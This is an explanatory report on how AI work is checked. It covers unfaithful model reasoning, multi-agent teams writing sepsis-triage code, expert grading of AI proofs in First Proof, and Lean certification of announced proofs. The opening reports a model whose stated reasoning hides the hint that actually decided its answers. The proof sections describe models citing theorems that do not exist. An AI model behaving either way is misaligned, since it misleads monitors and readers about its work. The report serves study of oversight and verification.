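Du and colleagues also found cases in which none of the reasoning seemed to matter. A model judged 100 accounts of personal conflicts, with or without a hint about who was to blame. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Its answer was usually fixed before it began to write, so a monitor that checked only whether each sentence was reasonable would reveal very little about why the model answered as it did.

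These experiments used small models and no tools. When an agent makes an edit or runs a command, the action has effects whatever role the reasoning played, so a grader can at least be sure that the action happened.

### When agents check one another

Developers often divide a large task among several agents, so it is natural to have them review each other's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such review keeps a team as safe as a single agent. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

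The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving money and catching potentially fatal cases. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient.

A single agent tended to put safety first. A team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and the manager gave each programmer one part of the program. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. Shared blind spots can't explain the gap, because the single agent ran on the same model as the team.

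Review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, helped much more, though the benefit varied across models. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write a safety specification.

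To find out why, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of the runs. It noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did all of these less often than single agents. The table compares each arrangement with an ordinary team, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
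|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to help by making sure someone tests the finished program. The document probably helps by making each programmer more cautious about its own part. That difference would explain why the two work well together.

The explanation is less certain than the effect, partly because Claude Sonnet had access to each run's outcome when it labelled the agents' behaviour. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A developer therefore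 can't assume that a team is safe because its members are safe alone, or because the same team did well on another task.

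## First Proof and the proofs of late 2026: who checks research mathematics

People can test an agent's program by running it, but someone usually has to read a new mathematical proof to judge it. First Proof, which a group of mathematicians began in February 2026, tests AI systems on research mathematics and publishes detailed records of how experts graded the answers. Later that year, AI companies announced proofs far too long for experts to read this way, and a program called a proof checker did part of the checking.

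### Ten questions without a marking scheme

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, but the solutions had never appeared online, so a model couldn't look them up. They posted the answers encrypted and invited anyone to try the questions before they released the solutions on 13 February.

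This first batch had no formal grading. A question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so an answer that differs from the author's can still be right. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that a human expert had to assess each answer, at least for now. Participants ran their own models and discussed the results online, and nobody verified how much people had helped the models.

The second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, was much stricter. The organisers collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages, ran four AI systems themselves, and gave each system 24 hours without human help. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

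### How the experts graded

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the grading in *First Proof Second Batch*. The problems' authors suggested referees who knew the field, and three agreed for each problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and received modest research funding for their work. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked.

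Referees gave the most weight to correctness, but also commented on new ideas, writing and citations. They chose one of four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in it would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** it isn't clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

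The first two counted as passes. The organisers told referees who couldn't decide between minor and major revisions to treat an error as minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix it without checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible solution could get nothing lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

Referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but each made an independent judgment. The editors then read the reports and settled on one verdict. In one case, referees hesitated between rejection and major revisions because a solution depended on a "fact" that appears nowhere in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, but the solution was still rejected. ProcessBench would probably have discarded a case like this, since it kept only solutions on which three experts agreed.

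Deciding whether a problem has been "solved" can take a lot of judgment, as another problem shows. Each weight in a list that adds up to 1 is counted independently with probability p, so the average total is p. For which values of p is the total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two are counted, which happens 35.2% of the time.

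The problem's authors had proved the inequality only for extremely small p, up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One system ruled out almost all values above 1/3 and proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as well as for another family of values. This partial answer was correct and passed, with all three referees recommending minor revisions. Two other systems claimed to settle the whole range, but their answers failed: both relied on lemmas that their sources did not contain, and referees found a counterexample to one of these lemmas. A program that compares final answers could easily have got these verdicts wrong.

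### Scores in June and October

No model took part in the grading, but the problems' authors used models beforehand to screen out questions that were too easy, and the systems used models to check their own work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, is a harness, software that calls one or more models many times. It mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but could also call Claude and Gemini.

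Of the 39 solutions submitted, 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. In October, First Proof (2026) reported on a third batch, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. The two batches compare as follows:

| System | Passed, June 2026 | Cost | Correct, October 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
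| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | – | – |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | – | – |
| MerLean | – | – | 4 of 10 | – |
| Anthropic's Siege | – | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Humanize, using the open model Kimi K3 | – | – | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

OpenAI's model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. ProofCouncil has nine results for June because a technical failure stopped it from answering one problem. The organisers thought it would probably have solved that problem, which may be why First Proof says ProofCouncil solved two more in October rather than three. The problems changed between batches, so the scores are a rough guide to progress.

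First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and a missing answer scoring 0. If a right proof gets 1 and a wrong one −1, a system gains on average from submitting only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Siege withheld answers to five problems and got three of the other five right. This may matter a good deal to referees, because they don't have to read the answers a system withholds.

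### Reading proofs that models wrote

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The referees explained why in their reports. Solutions tended to give meticulous detail on routine steps and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes justifying a key claim only by citing "standard arguments". One proof spelled out trivial algebra, and another used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee found a solution essentially flawless but very difficult to check line by line, because the technical parts were so tangled and poorly motivated.

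Some errors were hard to spot. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be exceptions with zero probability. That difference was the central difficulty of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. On a geometry problem, the same model cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

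Referees also flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions. For a problem about paper Möbius bands, ProofCouncil followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, partly line by line, and copied his labels without citing him. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but the solution passed because the mathematics was right. Citations had improved by October, but referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

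ProofCouncil solved the random-process problem by a new route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Recognising a good new argument is a large part of a referee's job, and a grader that mainly compares a proof with a reference solution may do this badly.

### More proofs than referees

First Proof's 30 referees took two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Refereeing all 722 at First Proof's pace would take about 1,100 days of expert work, even if none was longer than the solutions in the test.

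Model graders are an obvious way to reduce this work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a grader that found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. A nontrivial mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's main theorem, but a specific objection shows an expert where to start checking.

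*TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses models to judge proofs in theoretical computer science, and experts audit selected cases. Before scoring a proof, the system checks any results the proof cites against the original sources. This should catch some of the invented theorems that First Proof's referees had to track down by hand.

Neither approach makes a model's approval as reliable as a full expert review, partly because a new theorem has no reference solution to grade against. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) publishes the verdicts of people and three models on each submission, so readers can see where they differ. More records like this would make it easier to tell when a model's approval can be trusted in research mathematics.

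### What a proof checker does

A proof checker avoids the problem of judgment by accepting only proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used in this work. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement that uses them, and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that the program can also list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that an accepted proof depends on.

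ChatGPT's invented geometry theorem would therefore have failed in Lean. A proof can use an earlier theorem only if the file or a library contains that theorem with a proof that the kernel accepts. The model could have added the theorem as an axiom, but it would then have appeared in the list of axioms.

A language model that grades proofs reads ordinary prose and estimates whether the argument is sound. It may give a different verdict on a second reading, accept a flawed argument because it is written confidently, or miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. The kernel has none of these weaknesses. Its verdict is the same every time, so there is no reason to run it 64 times, as DeepSeek did with its verifier. It checks every line of a formal proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

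Lean's kernel rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense, and the rejection doesn't show whether the proof contains a good idea. A person or model also has to translate the whole argument into Lean, which can make it far longer.

A long search for a proof that a model grader accepts can turn up an invalid one. Lean prevents this, but the search may still turn up a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require in the Lean statement that the two numbers be prime. The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. Lean will accept this proof because it proves the statement in the file.

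### Does the theorem mean what the announcement says?

This has been an issue with several proofs announced in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a dispute over whether the proof's formal statement matches the intended one. The result also concerns a version of the equations with an added force, not the version in the famous prize problem.

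OpenAI's December work on four-dimensional spheres includes a proposed counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof of one. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the six accompanying papers also claim, among other things, that infinitely many counterexamples exist. The proof Lean accepted doesn't cover those broader claims.

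The Yang–Mills proof received the most careful public examination of this kind. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the theory without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The company gave the material to a committee of five experts led by the physicist David Gross.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones, and whether the proof agreed with the informal version. The committee didn't need to check each line of the Lean proof. Matching the definitions and statements is much harder here than for a statement about whole numbers, because a physicist's idea of a theory includes many properties,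 and a formal definition that leaves one out may describe something else.

Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't detect missing credit of this kind, because it records which theorems a proof uses but not where the author got the idea.

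Out of caution, the committee kept the proof private while it worked, which caused a separate dispute. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the Lean proof came out on GitHub on 10 November, after weeks of frustration among mathematicians. The written version was to come later. Lausson gives its length as 1,147 pages in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

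Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, and said that until physicists had discussed the matter openly, they would make future releases without delay. Early release lets many more people look for problems, but some will read the announcement long before anyone has checked the definitions.

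### Proofs that people understand and proofs they don't yet

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is an example of machine and human checking working well together. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a simple enough formula takes inputs of 0s and 1s, always gives a value between 0 and 1, and varies noticeably, then at least one of its inputs must have a substantial effect. One consequence is that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

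The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The conjecture's statement is much shorter than a definition of Yang–Mills theory, so there are fewer places where the formal and informal versions could differ.

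The Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a very different case. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. It consisted of a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading the Lean would take more than eight years of full-time work. Mathematicians had already agreed on the formal statement, so there is little doubt about what the proof proves. But *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* notes that the certificate arrived before any complete proof that people could read. The first guides for human readers reduced a central inequality to a list of assumptions that the guides did not themselves prove.

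The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance." The institute expects that getting from there to rigorous human understanding will be arduous. It offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. It says its rules are based on correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and it still sees value in an unhurried evaluation. A Lean certificate alone therefore doesn't meet the institute's standard.

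### Is a certificate enough?

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems. But they say solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

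The objection resembles the one against outcome rewards. When people solved the problems, a proof of a famous conjecture was good evidence of new understanding, because its author usually had to develop ideas that others could learn and reuse. A system that can produce a valid proof without a readable explanation weakens that connection, so aiming to solve more problems may bring less understanding than it used to. Abouzaid and colleagues similarly write that finding good questions and concepts matters at least as much in research as proving theorems.

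The case for relying on machines to check correctness is still strong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for a long proof. It divides refereeing into five questions, including whether the proof is correct and whether the exposition is adequate, and says that a proof assistant can settle one of them and part of another. Leaving that one question to the proof assistant would give referees more time for the rest. Anyone with the files can also rerun the check without trusting the company that produced the proof or the experts who approved it.

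How useful a certificate is also depends on what someone wants from the theorem. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always works may need only the certificate and a carefully checked statement. A mathematician who hopes to use the method on another problem also needs an explanation. The medallists' complaint is mainly about this second use, and a more reliable checker wouldn't resolve it. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof suggests that experts can sometimes understand an AI's proof within weeks, but 17 million lines will probably take them much longer.
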